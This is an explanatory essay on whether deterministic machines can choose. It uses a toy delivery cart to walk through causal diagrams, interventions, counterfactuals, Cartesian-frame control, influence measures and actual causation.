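# Can a Machine Choose? Causal Diagrams, Control and Decision in Deterministic Systems

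## What does it mean to ask whether a machine can choose?

In a deterministic system, the present state and inputs fix the next state. An ordinary computer program is the standard example, since it gives the same output whenever it starts from the same state with the same input. Philosophers have long argued over whether anything deterministic can make choices, usually with human beings in mind and under the heading of free will. Computer scientists took up the question when they began to write programs that plan. Part of the question concerns cause and effect inside the machine, and causal diagrams are a well-developed tool for studying that part. A causal diagram is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables directly affect which. It may help to show which events each part of a machine controls, and perhaps where in the machine a decision takes place.

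A typical chess program lists the legal moves in a position, estimates how the game would go after each one, and plays the move with the best score. People say that the program chose the move, and this is more than a figure of speech, since it did go through a list of moves. Yet anyone with a copy of the code and the position could have worked out the move beforehand. Thirty or so moves were open in the sense that the program considered them, but that code in that state could have produced only one.

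Adding randomness does not help much. In a passage that appears in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, the philosophers Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett point out that a computer's random number generator runs a fixed function and yields the same digits each time the machine restarts. A program could instead read real noise from a physical device, but the noise is one more input, and the program still responds to it in a fixed way.

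McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that some strategy will reach its goal. People often decide by working out the results of the different actions they can perform. A program that decides in the same way needs an exact sense of "can", and must use it to show that it "has these alternatives without denying that it is a deterministic machine". The machine they had in mind was a set of finite automata, which are boxes with a limited number of internal states that exchange signals at each tick of a clock. If a(t) is the state of a box at time t and s(t) stands for the signals that reach it, the next state is a(t + 1) = A(a(t), s(t)), where A is a fixed function. The starting states and the outside inputs therefore determine everything the system will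 do.

The word "choose" combines three questions that have separate answers. The first is what a part of the machine can affect. A door latch affects whether the door opens, but nobody thinks it chooses. The second is whether the part selects among alternatives, meaning that some process inside it represents several options and picks one. A program could do that with its output cable unplugged, and its selection would then affect nothing outside the machine. The third is whether the alternatives are real, or whether all but one of the options a deterministic machine represents were impossible from the start.

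The long dispute about real alternatives is mainly between compatibilists and incompatibilists. *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) defines compatibilism as the thesis that free will can exist in a deterministic world, and incompatibilism as the thesis that free will is possible, but never in a deterministic world. These definitions leave room for a third position, that nobody could have free will in any world. Incompatibilists commonly argue that in a deterministic world the past and the laws of nature together leave only one possible future, so no one can do anything other than what they do (*Compatibilism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004). Much of this literature is mainly about moral responsibility. Choice is a narrower topic, since one can ask whether a program chose its move without asking whether it deserves credit for winning.

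Philosophers use "determinism" for the claim that a complete description of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, entails a complete description at every other time. The puzzle about machines arises from a much weaker property, that the same state and input lead to the same next state. Engineers build digital hardware to have this property, and they succeed well enough whether or not the underlying physics involves chance. McCarthy and Hayes set modern physics aside in a footnote as irrelevant to the free will problem. Many people hear "mechanical choice" as a contradiction in terms, as Drescher (2009) remarked in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* before arguing that a deterministic universe has room for choices.

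### The delivery cart

A simple example is a toy delivery machine, a cart that comes to a fork where an obstacle blocks one of two lanes, left (L) or right (R). A sensor detects which lane is blocked. A part called the chooser takes the sensor's reading, predicts the result of taking each lane, compares the predictions, and outputs the lane it predicts will get the cart to its destination. A relay, a passive part that passes on its input by a fixed rule, carries this output to the wheels. The output also goes to a lamp on the side of the cart, which lights for L, stays dark for R, and affects nothing.

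| Variable | What it stands for | Rule | Run with B = L | Same run, C set to L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | the blocked lane | comes from outside | L | L |
| S | the sensor's reading | S = B | L | L |
| C | the chooser's output | the lane with predicted arrival, given S | R | L |
| Q | the relay's signal | Q = C | R | L |
| W | the lane the wheels take | W = Q | R | L |
| A | arrival | 1 if W differs from B, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
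| P | the lamp | lit if C = L, otherwise dark | dark | lit |

The rules in the middle column are structural equations, which give each variable's value from the values of its direct causes. The equals sign works in one direction only, so S = B means that the blocked lane determines the sensor's reading, and tampering with the sensor would not move the obstacle. The causal diagram has an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on its left. The main path is B → S → C → Q → W → A. There is also an arrow from C to P, and one from B to A because arrival depends on where the obstacle is as well as on where the wheels go.

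No arrow leads into B, so its value must come from outside the model. Given that value, the equations determine everything else in order, which is what determinism means in a diagram of this kind. If B = L, the sensor reads L. The chooser predicts failure for L and arrival for R, so it outputs R. The relay and the wheels follow that output, and the cart arrives.

The arrows carry less information than the equations. They show that A depends on both W and B, but not that W and B have to differ. The arrows also depend on which variables the model includes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. In the cart, C affects W only through the relay, but a diagram without Q would have an arrow directly from C to W. Every such model also assumes many background conditions. Here, the equations hold only if the battery has charge and the road is dry.

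### Setting a variable and observing it

The last column of the table records an intervention. Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, which cuts the arrows into it and leaves the other rules unchanged. In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2017) writes the operation as do(X = x) and describes it as "mini-surgery" on the model, which replaces the equation that normally gives X its value with X = x. For do(C = L), a technician could unplug the chooser and feed the signal L into the line that leaves it. The obstacle is still on the left and the sensor still reads L, because changes travel only in the direction of the arrows. The relay passes on L, the lamp lights, the wheels turn left and the cart fails to arrive.

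This calculation shows how determinism differs from fatalism, the idea that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who first hear of determinism often take it to mean that their choices make no difference. The cart is a counterexample. Its state and input fixed its arrival in advance, but they did so through the chooser's output, and a different output would have sent the cart into the obstacle.

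If setting a variable required a free agent, an account of choice in terms of interventions would be circular. Some approaches do start from an agent. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, the statistician Dawid (2020) supposes a decision-maker who chooses freely among a set of actions, and so gives the action no probability distribution. But the formalism does not require an agent. On the interventionist view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention is any causal process that comes from outside the system in the right way, and it need not involve human action. A mouse that gnaws through the chooser's cable and shorts it to L would intervene just as the technician does, so the account is not circular for the cart.

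Observing that C = L is quite another thing from setting it. Suppose the obstacle is on the left in half of all runs and on the right in the other half. When nobody interferes, the chooser puts out L only if the obstacle is on the right, so an onlooker sees the cart arrive every time C = L. Set C to L regardless of the sensor, and the cart arrives only when the obstacle happens to be on the right:

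P(A = 1 | C = L) = 1, but P(A = 1 | do(C = L)) = 1/2.

The gap arises because B affects the chooser's output by one route and arrival by another. Dawid's notation distinguishes the two cases with a regime indicator, a variable that records whether someone set the treatment to a given value or left it to arise naturally. A decision-maker can answer their question directly from observational records when the outcome, given the treatment, has the same distribution in every regime, but in the cart that distribution differs between regimes.

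Pearl lists the absurd results of ignoring the difference when making decisions. Patients would avoid the doctor to lower the probability that they are seriously ill, and people would tamper with barometers to prevent storms. The cart's lamp is like the barometer, because the left lane is clear whenever the lamp is lit, but lighting it by hand does not clear the lane.

The chooser would fail if it made the same mistake. If it rated each lane by how often the cart arrived in past runs with that output, L and R would both score 1, and the scores would give it no basis for choosing between them. To compare the lanes, it has to hold the sensor's reading fixed and vary its own output, which means reasoning about do(C = L) and do(C = R).

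There is a further catch, and it is peculiar to deterministic parts. Pearl gives a formula for computing the effect of an intervention from ordinary records, without any knowledge of the equations. Write z for the variables that come before the action and y for those that come after. Then

P(x, y, z | do(X = x\*)) = P(x, y, z) / P(x | z) if x = x\*, and 0 otherwise.

If we apply the formula to the cart, with C as the action and the obstacle on the left, it gives no answer, because the cart never outputs L in that situation and the numerator and denominator are both zero. More data would not help. A deterministic part always gives the same output for the same complete set of inputs, so its records contain no case of the alternative. To learn what would follow from a different output, someone has to know the rules of the remaining parts or set the variable from outside.

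Questions about the output the chooser did not give concern counterfactuals, which are statements of what would have happened had something been different. To evaluate a counterfactual, we apply the method for interventions to a particular run. We keep the outside inputs as they were in that run, replace one equation, and solve the rest. For the run with B = L, the statement "had the chooser put out L, the cart would not have arrived" is true. Dawid prefers to call a supposition about a new case "hypothetical" and to reserve "counterfactual" for one that contradicts a known fact. In the cart example, the calculation is the same for both, provided that B is known.

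A rival way of reasoning, which philosophers call backtracking, runs from an effect to its causes and gives the opposite answer. The chooser puts out L only when the sensor reads R, so if it had put out L, the obstacle would have been on the right and the cart would have arrived. Structural counterfactuals exclude backtracking because the intervention cuts the arrow from S to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this cut to the minor "miracle" by which the philosopher David Lewis imagined such suppositions coming true. Excluding backtracking is sensible for anyone who wants to know what an output causes. But the cart's own rule forbids the combination of S = L and C = L, so an incompatibilist can fairly ask whether the calculation describes something the cart could have done or only what a broken cart would do.

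McCarthy and Hayes had the essentials of this in 1969. They defined what a part can do by disconnecting its output lines and feeding in signals from outside, and they read certain counterfactuals in the same way. For "If I had struck this match yesterday at this time it would have lit", they supposed a break where the nerves leave the head, or at the output of what they called a "decision box", with the signals for striking the match sent out from there. Whether the match would have lit is then a definite question, whose answer depends on whether it was wet, among other things. They considered such answers useful because a program that can work out that another action would have succeeded has a way to learn from its mistakes.

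### The twin with the lookup table

A second cart could be identical to the first except that a lookup table replaces the chooser. A lookup table is a stored list that gives an output for each input without comparing consequences. This one has two lines: if S = L, output R; if S = R, output L. The last two columns of the table above would be unchanged. No intervention on the seven variables would distinguish the carts either, because the chooser and the lookup table give the same output for each sensor reading, namely the lane that S does not indicate.

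So this diagram gives no grounds for saying that only the first cart chooses. Someone who cares only about behaviour may conclude that there are no such grounds anywhere, and that either both carts choose or neither does. McCarthy and Hayes saw the same problem with intelligence, and allowed that an entity might pass every behavioural test without being organised inside as people seem to be. McCarthy later favoured the inner process. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002) ties free will to picking the action whose consequences appear most preferred, and the two-line list does not include consequences. Real chess programs can combine the two designs. Many play their opening moves from a stored book and search only when the book runs out, and an opponent who sees only the moves may not notice the change.

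## Which events can one part of a machine control?

A part of a machine affects the rest only through the signals it sends out, and McCarthy and Hayes based their definition of "can" on this fact. They consider a system of automata with no outside inputs, and imagine cutting the output lines of one part, p, and feeding signals into those lines instead. If some sequence of signals would eventually bring the system from situation s into a state that satisfies a condition π, such as "part 2 is in an even-numbered state", then p can bring about π in s, written can(p, π, s). This definition does not depend on the rule inside p that determines which signals it will actually send.

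The worked example has three parts. Parts 1 and 3 send signals to part 2, and part 2 sends a signal to part 1. The states of the parts are a₁, a₂ and a₃, and their signals are s₁, s₂ and s₃.

| Part | Next state | Signal it sends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ + s₂ | s₁ = 2 if a₁ = 0, otherwise 1 |
| 2 | a₂ + s₁ + 2s₃ | s₂ = 1 |
| 3 | 0 if a₃ = 0, otherwise a₃ + 1 | s₃ = 0 if a₃ = 0, otherwise 1 |

Every part starts in state 0. Part 3 stays in state 0 and keeps sending 0. Part 1 sends 2 at the first tick, moves to state 1, and sends 1 at every tick after that. Part 2 therefore goes through states 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and never enters state 1.

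If we unplug part 1 and feed the signal 1 into its line at the first tick, part 2 moves from 0 to 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. So part 1 can put part 2 in state 1, although it never will. If we unplug part 3 instead, part 1 still sends 2 at the first tick, so part 2 moves to 2 or 4, depending on the signal we feed into part 3's line, and only counts upwards from there. So part 3 cannot put part 2 in state 1. It does have some power over part 2, since it can put part 2 in state 4 after one tick, when part 2 would otherwise be in state 2.

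McCarthy and Hayes left the checking to the reader, and it reveals a condition they did not mention. Part 3 fails only if its line is limited to 0 and 1. If the line could carry −1, part 2 would go from 0 to 0 + 2 − 2 = 0 at the first tick, and part 1's next signal would take it to 1. So to work out what a part can do, we need to know which signals it could send as well as how the parts are wired.

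Cutting a part's output line and feeding in a chosen value is an intervention. For example, feeding 1 into part 1's line at the first tick is do(s₁ = 1) for that tick. McCarthy and Hayes used such interventions about three decades before Pearl's do-operator became standard. Their "can" adds a search over the interventions on a part's output lines, and the part can bring about π if π follows under at least one of them.

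McCarthy returned to the definition in a draft *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988), which discusses two books by Dennett. He imagined a robot that has to paint a ceiling and a stepladder. The robot should infer that it can do the jobs in either order, and then start with the ceiling because that keeps paint off its feet. It can reason this way without predicting its own actions, so it avoids a paradox. The robot would be useless if it reasoned instead that it was a deterministic device and could only start with whichever job it was fated to do first. On this definition, "part 1 can, but it won't" is consistent.

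### Outside inputs and the place of the cut

The cart has an outside input, the position of the obstacle, and the definition above does not cover outside inputs. McCarthy and Hayes offered two extensions and said they did not know which was preferable. Under the stricter one, can_a, a part can achieve a goal if some fixed sequence of its outputs would achieve it whatever the outside inputs are. Under the more generous one, can_b, a part can achieve a goal if some automaton put in its place would achieve it whatever the outside inputs are, and that automaton's outputs may depend on the inputs it receives.

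| Version | What has to exist | Can the chooser make the cart arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| can_a | one sequence of outputs that works for every outside input | No: L fails with the obstacle on the left, R with it on the right |
| can_b | one policy that works for every outside input | Yes: output the lane that the sensor does not indicate |

A policy is a rule that gives an output for every input a part may receive. If a part can_a do something, it can_b also do it, because a policy may give the same output for every input.

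In both versions, a part's ability depends on its position in the machine, not on its internal workings. Suppose a fault makes the chooser output L every time. By the can_b test, the faulty chooser can still make the cart arrive, because a working one in the same position would. McCarthy and Hayes admitted this was "somewhat counter-intuitive" when the part is a person, and suggested making it less so by moving the cut between the part and the rest of the system further inside the person.

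If we cut at the joints, we can sensibly ask whether someone could fit through a hole, but we must also say they can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would carry them over. If we cut where nerve signals reach the muscles, the person can no longer jump over the building, because their muscles limit how they can move. But they can ride a unicycle even if they never learned how, because the right nerve signals would keep them upright. To get closer to the ordinary use of "can", McCarthy and Hayes imagined an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain, which holds the person's knowledge. With the cut there, someone cannot dial the President's secret telephone number, because they do not know it, though they could dial the same digits if somebody read them out. Even this cut does not account for "I cannot go without saying goodbye,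 because this would hurt the child's feelings".

The cart shows the same effect on a small scale. If rust stops the steering from turning left, a technician who cuts at the wheels and sets W = L by hand will find that the cart can go left. If the technician cuts at the chooser instead, the cart cannot go left, because the signal L has no effect. Both answers are valid, but they use different notions of "can". We could narrow the notion until the cart can do only what it actually does, but then the word "can" would be superfluous. McCarthy and Hayes concluded that nobody should look for a single best notion, since people use several, sometimes in one sentence. The answer also depends on how we divide the system into parts, which they illustrated with a Martian who treats all the heads in a room as one part.

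### Interventions that a part could carry out

Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026), in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*, add the limits to the model without moving the cut. They are concerned with blame. Suppose a person can abort a process only if an alarm sounds and there is enough time to respond, and a bad outcome follows unless they abort. The alarm sounds, but there is too little time. Setting "the human aborts" to true prevents the bad outcome in the model, which wrongly suggests that the person had that option. The useful question is why there was so little time, and the answer may be the speed of the automation or the design of the warning.

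Their remedy is to count only interventions that an agent could carry out. Each agent may set certain variables, once each. Every such action uses up some of the agent's limited resources and has a gate, a condition that must hold before the agent can take the action. The gate may depend on what the agent can observe at that moment. An agent can feasibly bring about an outcome if the outcome holds in the model after some sequence of the agent's own actions, where the agent has enough resources for each action and each gate is open when its action's turn comes.

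"Can a Machine Choose?" gives the example of a pause switch that works only if at least k of n people approve. If k is greater than 1, no single person can prevent the loss that the switch guards against, but a group of k can if they have the resources to approve and the approval window is still open. After it closes, no group can. An ordinary causal model lets someone prevent the loss by intervening directly on "the system pauses", but none of the people can set that variable.

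If every action is free and every gate is open, the proposal reduces to ordinary interventions on the agent's own variables, which is very close to the 1969 test. Chakraborty and colleagues also show that, even when the model is fully known, deciding whether an agent can reach a goal through some feasible sequence of limited length is NP-complete. Solutions to problems in this class are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case. The proof uses an agent that can set n yes-or-no variables, with an outcome that depends on them through a logical formula. The agent can bring about the outcome exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard hard problem. Every action in the proof is free and every gate is open, so the difficulty comes from the number of combinations and would affect the plain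 notion of "can" as well.

In the cart, a gate could make the signal L available only when the battery holds enough charge for a left turn. A gate could equally make L available only when the sensor reads R, which describes the chooser's behaviour correctly but leaves the chooser able to do only what it does. Chakraborty and colleagues let rules, norms and contracts act as gates, so even the reluctance to leave without saying goodbye could become one. The formalism does not determine which facts about a part limit its options and which explain how it picks among them, so someone still has to decide.

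### Ensuring, preventing and observing

To say that a part can bring about an event is not yet to say that the part controls it. Control also requires that the part could have kept the event from happening. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, gives exact definitions of both. A Cartesian frame is one way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment. It has a set X of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a function that gives the world x · e that results from option x in environment e. (Garrabrant uses other letters, some of which already have a meaning in the cart.) An event V is the set of worlds in which something happens. Then:

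Ensure = { V : for some x in X, x · e is in V for every e in E }

Prevent = { V : for some x in X, x · e is outside V for every e in E }

Control = Ensure ∩ Prevent

We can write the frame as a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each environment. The agent ensures an event if at least one whole row lies inside the event, prevents it if at least one whole row lies outside, and controls it if the table has a row of each kind. In a later paper with the same title, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) state that the theory starts from an agent that can choose freely among its options. We can therefore use the formalism to work out what follows from having options, but not to show that a deterministic part has any.

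For the cart, let the environments be the two positions of the obstacle. The chooser could follow four policies, two of which ignore the sensor.

| Option | Obstacle on the left | Obstacle on the right |
|---|---|---|
| always L | goes left, fails | goes left, arrives |
| always R | goes right, arrives | goes right, fails |
| the lane the sensor does not indicate | goes right, arrives | goes left, arrives |
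| the lane the sensor indicates | goes left, fails | goes right, fails |

If the chooser has only the fixed outputs in the top two rows, it controls which lane the wheels take, because one row guarantees left and the other rules it out. It does not control arrival, because each row contains one success and one failure. With all four rows, it controls arrival too, because the third row guarantees it and the fourth rules it out. Control with the two fixed outputs means that can_a holds for both an event and its opposite, and control with the full set of policies means that can_b does.

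If we know that the obstacle is on the left, the table has a single column, and the fixed outputs are enough to control arrival, because R guarantees it and L rules it out. So the claim that the chooser controls arrival can be true of one run but false of the cart in general, depending on how many environments we consider.

Garrabrant defines observation in the same style. An agent observes V if it can make its choice depend on V:

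Observe = { V : for every x₀ and x₁ in X, some x in X has the same result as x₀ wherever x · e is in V, and the same result as x₁ wherever x · e is outside V }

With all four policies, the chooser observes which lane is blocked, because for any two rows of the table, some row matches the first when the obstacle is on the left and the second when it is on the right. With only the top two rows, it observes only trivial events, those that always or never happen, because neither row combines L for one obstacle position with R for the other.

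If there is at least one environment, an agent cannot both control and observe the same event. Suppose an agent observes V, and some column contains a result outside V, from option x₀, and a result inside V, from option x₁. By the definition of observation, some option x has the same result as x₀ whenever x's result is in V, and the same result as x₁ whenever x's result is outside V. In that column, if the result of x is inside V, it equals the result of x₀, which is outside. If it is outside V, it equals the result of x₁, which is inside. Both cases are impossible, so each column lies wholly inside V or wholly outside it. But control of V requires one row wholly inside V and another wholly outside it, so every column would contain results both inside and outside V. If there are no environments, any condition on every environment holds automatically, so an agent with at least one option would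 count as both controlling and observing every event.

The result applies to a single choice and uses "observe" in a technical sense. A chooser with a camera on the wheels would find out which way they turned, but it could not make that turn depend on what the camera recorded. Garrabrant notes in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* that the result suggests a direction of time, with the events an agent can observe coming before those it can control. An agent with only one option, such as a brick, counts as observing every event, because that option satisfies every instruction of the form "if V, act like x₀, otherwise act like x₁". A long list of observed events is therefore not a sign of perception.

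### The relay controls what the chooser controls

The same analysis applies to the relay. If it could invert the chooser's signal as well as copy it, those two options would be enough for it to control whether the cart arrives. While the chooser works as usual, copying gets the cart to its destination wherever the obstacle is, and inverting always sends the cart into the obstacle. If the relay could also send a constant L or a constant R, its table would have the same four rows as the chooser's, and it would control the lane as well.

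The sensor passes the same test. If it could report the obstacle's position correctly, report it wrongly, always give one reading, or always give the other, the working chooser and relay would turn those four policies into the same four rows. Any part on the path from the obstacle to the wheels can have this control if the parts after it preserve the difference between its signals.

The lamp does distinguish the chooser from the relay, because only the chooser's output reaches the lamp and controls whether it lights. But this difference depends on where the lamp is connected. If someone connected it after the relay, the relay would control it too, and nobody would say that the relay had begun to choose.

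If a part's options include only what its construction allows, neither the relay nor the chooser controls anything. The real relay cannot invert anything, so it has one option. The chooser also has only one, because its construction gives it a single policy, which is to output the lane with predicted arrival. If we count policies the chooser does not follow among its options, we should do the same for the relay. Some further test has to separate them, for instance whether the part's policy would change if its outputs had different consequences.

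Frames also cannot distinguish the planning chooser from the lookup table. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two options as the same act if they lead to the same result in every environment, and two frames as equivalent if they match once duplicate rows and columns are removed. Both designs give the third row of the table. This simplification is reasonable for studying what an agent can do, but it removes the information needed to find out how the agent does it.

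An even simpler reason why control does not amount to choice is that the formalism treats agent and environment alike. Garrabrant shows that swapping a frame's rows and columns produces another legitimate frame. In the swapped frame for the cart, the obstacle is the agent. It has two options, left and right, and controls which lane is blocked.

### Degrees of influence

Adding a single environment can remove all of an agent's control in this sense, because the guarantee has to hold in every environment. Garrabrant's example is an agent that can carry an umbrella or leave it at home. If the environments include one in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, any event the agent can ensure has to include the meteor's world and any event it can prevent has to exclude it, so the agent controls nothing. Likewise, if the cart's environments include one in which a dead battery keeps the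 wheels from ever moving, no option guarantees the left lane, and the chooser loses control of everything it controlled before. Garrabrant avoids this problem by stating the assumption, so that the agent has control given that no meteor strikes.

Some writers conclude that control is an illusion. *Reframing AI Loss of Control (2026)*, which reviews definitions from engineering and philosophy, reports an argument by Watson and Brezovec that outsiders can only "perturb" a system, never control it. One of their examples is politics, where nobody knows the rules by which the system responds. The cart's rules are known, and the definitions above require only a perturbation with a predictable result. For systems between these extremes, it is more useful to ask how much influence a part has.

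Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measure influence in a particular situation. They were training simulated robots by trial and error, and a robot arm can affect an object on a table only when it is close enough to touch it. Write U for the action, Y for the next state of the object and s for the current situation. Their measure, causal action influence, is

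I(Y; U | s) = average over actions u of D( P(Y | s, u) ‖ P(Y | s) ).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares what we expect of the object when we know the action with what we expect when we do not. If the arm is out of reach, the two are the same for every action, so the influence is zero. The influence also equals H(Y | s) − H(Y | U, s), where H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. It therefore measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the object.

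Suppose the cart's obstacle is on the left and a coin toss sets the chooser's output to L or R. We have one bit of uncertainty about arrival before we know the output and none after, so the influence is one bit. If we leave the obstacle's position out of s, and it is equally likely to be on either side, the influence on arrival drops to zero because each output succeeds half the time. This matches the result from the frames, where the fixed outputs control arrival when the obstacle's position is settled but not across both positions.

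The coin is necessary because a deterministic chooser's records contain no case of the other output. Seitzer and colleagues prove that if the object depends on the action under one random way of picking actions, it does so under every way that gives each action a nonzero probability, so picking uniformly is enough to detect influence. They count an agent as "in control" of an object whenever any such dependence exists. This is a much weaker condition than Garrabrant's, which requires that the agent be able both to guarantee an event and to rule it out. If the relay flips one signal in ten, no output guarantees a lane, so the chooser controls neither lane in Garrabrant's sense, but its influence on the wheels is still about 0.53 bits, down from 1.

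To use the measure on robots, Seitzer and colleagues trained a neural network to predict an object's next position from the situation and the action, and compared its predictions for 64 random actions. They tested it on a simple task, in which an agent slides an object by bumping into it, and on a simulated arm that picks objects up. Its average precision, a score that is 1 for perfect detection, was 0.98 on the sliding task and 0.96 on the arm. A detector that used the simulator's record of contacts scored 0.78 and 0.77. But the correct answers for the arm came from a rule of thumb about how far it can move in one step, so the 0.96 shows agreement with that rule. The measure also does not show whether a particular action made a difference. An arm that is close to an object and moves away counts as influencing it, because a different movement would have touched it.

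Empowerment is a related measure that other researchers had already used to make learning agents explore. It is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to a future state, that is, the largest amount of information that the actions could carry:

empowerment(s) = max over π of I(Y; U | s),

where π is a way of picking actions at random and Y is now the whole future state. For a deterministic system with a known starting state, this comes to log₂ of the number of different states that the agent's actions can lead to. The chooser can bring about two, so its empowerment is one bit. Suppose we give it a third output that also sends the cart right. The number of results is still two and the empowerment is still one bit. Causal action influence with uniform actions falls to about 0.92 bits, because right now comes up twice as often as left. Seitzer and colleagues describe their measure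 as a lower bound on one-step empowerment that is easier to compute and that applies to one object at a time.

*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations (2024)* relaxes the requirement of a guarantee in a different way. It extends ensuring, preventing and controlling to worlds with several agents, and adds "manageability", which an agent has if it can ensure something provided the others behave in particular ways with a given certainty. This would suit a cart that shares the road with other carts. But measuring the degree of control does no better than Garrabrant's definitions at identifying the chooser. If a coin toss sets the relay's signal and the obstacle is on the left, the relay also has one bit of influence on arrival.

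### What the controller wants

A noise generator wired to the wheels would score as well as the chooser on both measures, but it would be strange to say that the noise generator controls the cart. Dennett (2019), in an Amherst Lecture in Philosophy, says that causation and control "are not the same thing", and gives remote control and ballistic trajectories as examples. Someone who throws a ball causes its whole flight but cannot correct it after letting go, while the pilot of a model aeroplane can keep steering. The chooser is more like the thrower, because it sends only one signal and cannot correct the cart's course if the obstacle moves after the sensor has read its position.

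Dennett defined control in *Elbow Room* (1984), one of the two books that McCarthy reviewed. Roughly, A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. McCarthy and Hayes used their cut to define a similar ability, but Dennett's definition adds the requirement that A want something. By this definition, neither the noise generator nor the relay controls anything, since neither wants the cart to take a particular lane.

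McCarthy complained in his review that Dennett was never as concrete as the 1969 paper, and the complaint has some force here. An engineer can test whether a signal would turn the wheels, but the definition gives no procedure for finding out what a part wants. The chooser is a fairly easy case because it rates the lanes by whether the cart would arrive. The lookup table sends the cart down the same lanes without rating them, so it is much harder to say whether the table wants the cart to arrive.

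## Which parts drive an outcome and which only pass it on?

A part's control covers everything it could bring about, including things that never happen, but credit is usually given for a single run. When the obstacle is on the left and the cart arrives, most people would say that the chooser got it there and the relay only passed on the signal. In this sense, a part drives an outcome if its output was a cause of the outcome and mattered more than the signals that carried that output. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have developed ways to identify and rank the causes of a single event without referring to desires.

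### The but-for test

Under the standard legal test, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. In structural equations, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and some intervention do(X = x′) would have prevented the outcome.

In the run with B = L, the cart would not have arrived if the chooser had output L, so the chooser's output passes the but-for test. The relay's signal, the position of the wheels and even the sensor's reading also pass, because changing any of them would have sent the cart left. The lamp fails, because changing it would not have stopped the cart from arriving. Like the definition of control, the but-for test gives no basis for favouring one link in the chain over another.

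The obstacle's position fails too. If the obstacle had been on the right, the sensor would have read R, and the cart would have turned left and arrived anyway.

The but-for test also misses some events that nearly everyone regards as causes. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) discusses a well-known case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's rock would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown, so her throw is not a cause by the but-for test.

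### Actual causes

Halpern and Pearl proposed a more permissive definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. Write H for a set of variables that we hold fixed and h for the values they actually had. X may be one variable or several together. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and the outcome both occurred.
- AC2: for some set H and some alternative value x′, the outcome would not have occurred under do(X = x′, H = h).
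- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller set of the variables in X meets the other two conditions.

AC3 removes irrelevant additions. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing does not count as a further cause. AC2 is the but-for test, except that we may hold other facts fixed as they actually were. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because no set of facts we hold fixed would make whether the bottle breaks depend on it.

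The 2001 and 2005 versions also let us set the variables in H to values they never had, so they needed an extra condition to avoid counting Billy's throw as a cause. The versions differ most clearly when two events are each enough for the outcome. If lightning and an arsonist's match both ignite a dry forest, and either alone would have burned it down, the earlier versions count each as a cause, while the 2015 version counts the two together as the cause and each as only part of it.

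| Change to the run with B = L | Result with nothing held | Result with other variables held | Actual cause of arrival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B from L to R | arrives | fails if C stays at R | yes |
| S from L to R | fails | not needed | yes |
| C from R to L | fails | not needed | yes |
| Q from R to L | fails | not needed | yes |
| W from R to L | fails | not needed | yes |
| P from dark to lit | arrives | arrives whatever we hold | no |

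When H is empty, AC2 reduces to the but-for test, so every part that passed before still passes. The blocked lane, B, now passes too, and only the lamp fails. If we hold the chooser's output at R and move the obstacle to the right, the cart runs into it. So given that the cart went right, it arrived because the obstacle was on the left. (Strictly, the definition applies only to variables that have an equation, so we have to give B one that copies its value from some outside factor.)

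Calling the obstacle a cause of the cart's arrival is odd, and Halpern describes a case that is odd in the same way. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. All three versions of the definition count the antidote as a cause of survival because, if we hold the poisoning fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote. But the assassin would not have added the poison if the antidote had not been there. To avoid this result, Halpern favours counting only contingencies at least as normal as what actually happened. This rules out the contingency in which the assassin adds poison without the antidote, since it contradicts the story.

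In the cart example, this remedy would exclude the obstacle, because a chooser that outputs R when the sensor reads R is breaking its own rule. But it would also exclude the chooser, because the contingency that makes its output a cause has it output L when the sensor reads L, which breaks the same rule. The relay would have to invert its signal to count as a cause. Every "yes" in the table depends on a contingency in which something departs from its equation. To keep the chooser and exclude the rest, we would have to treat its departures as more normal than theirs, perhaps because we already think of it as the part with options.

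A part can also choose without causing the outcome. Halpern considers a railway engineer who flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. In a model with one variable for the track, flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival. Similarly, if the road crew removed the obstacle and the chooser still compared the lanes and picked one, its output would not be a cause of the cart's arrival, though its pick would be as much a choice as before.

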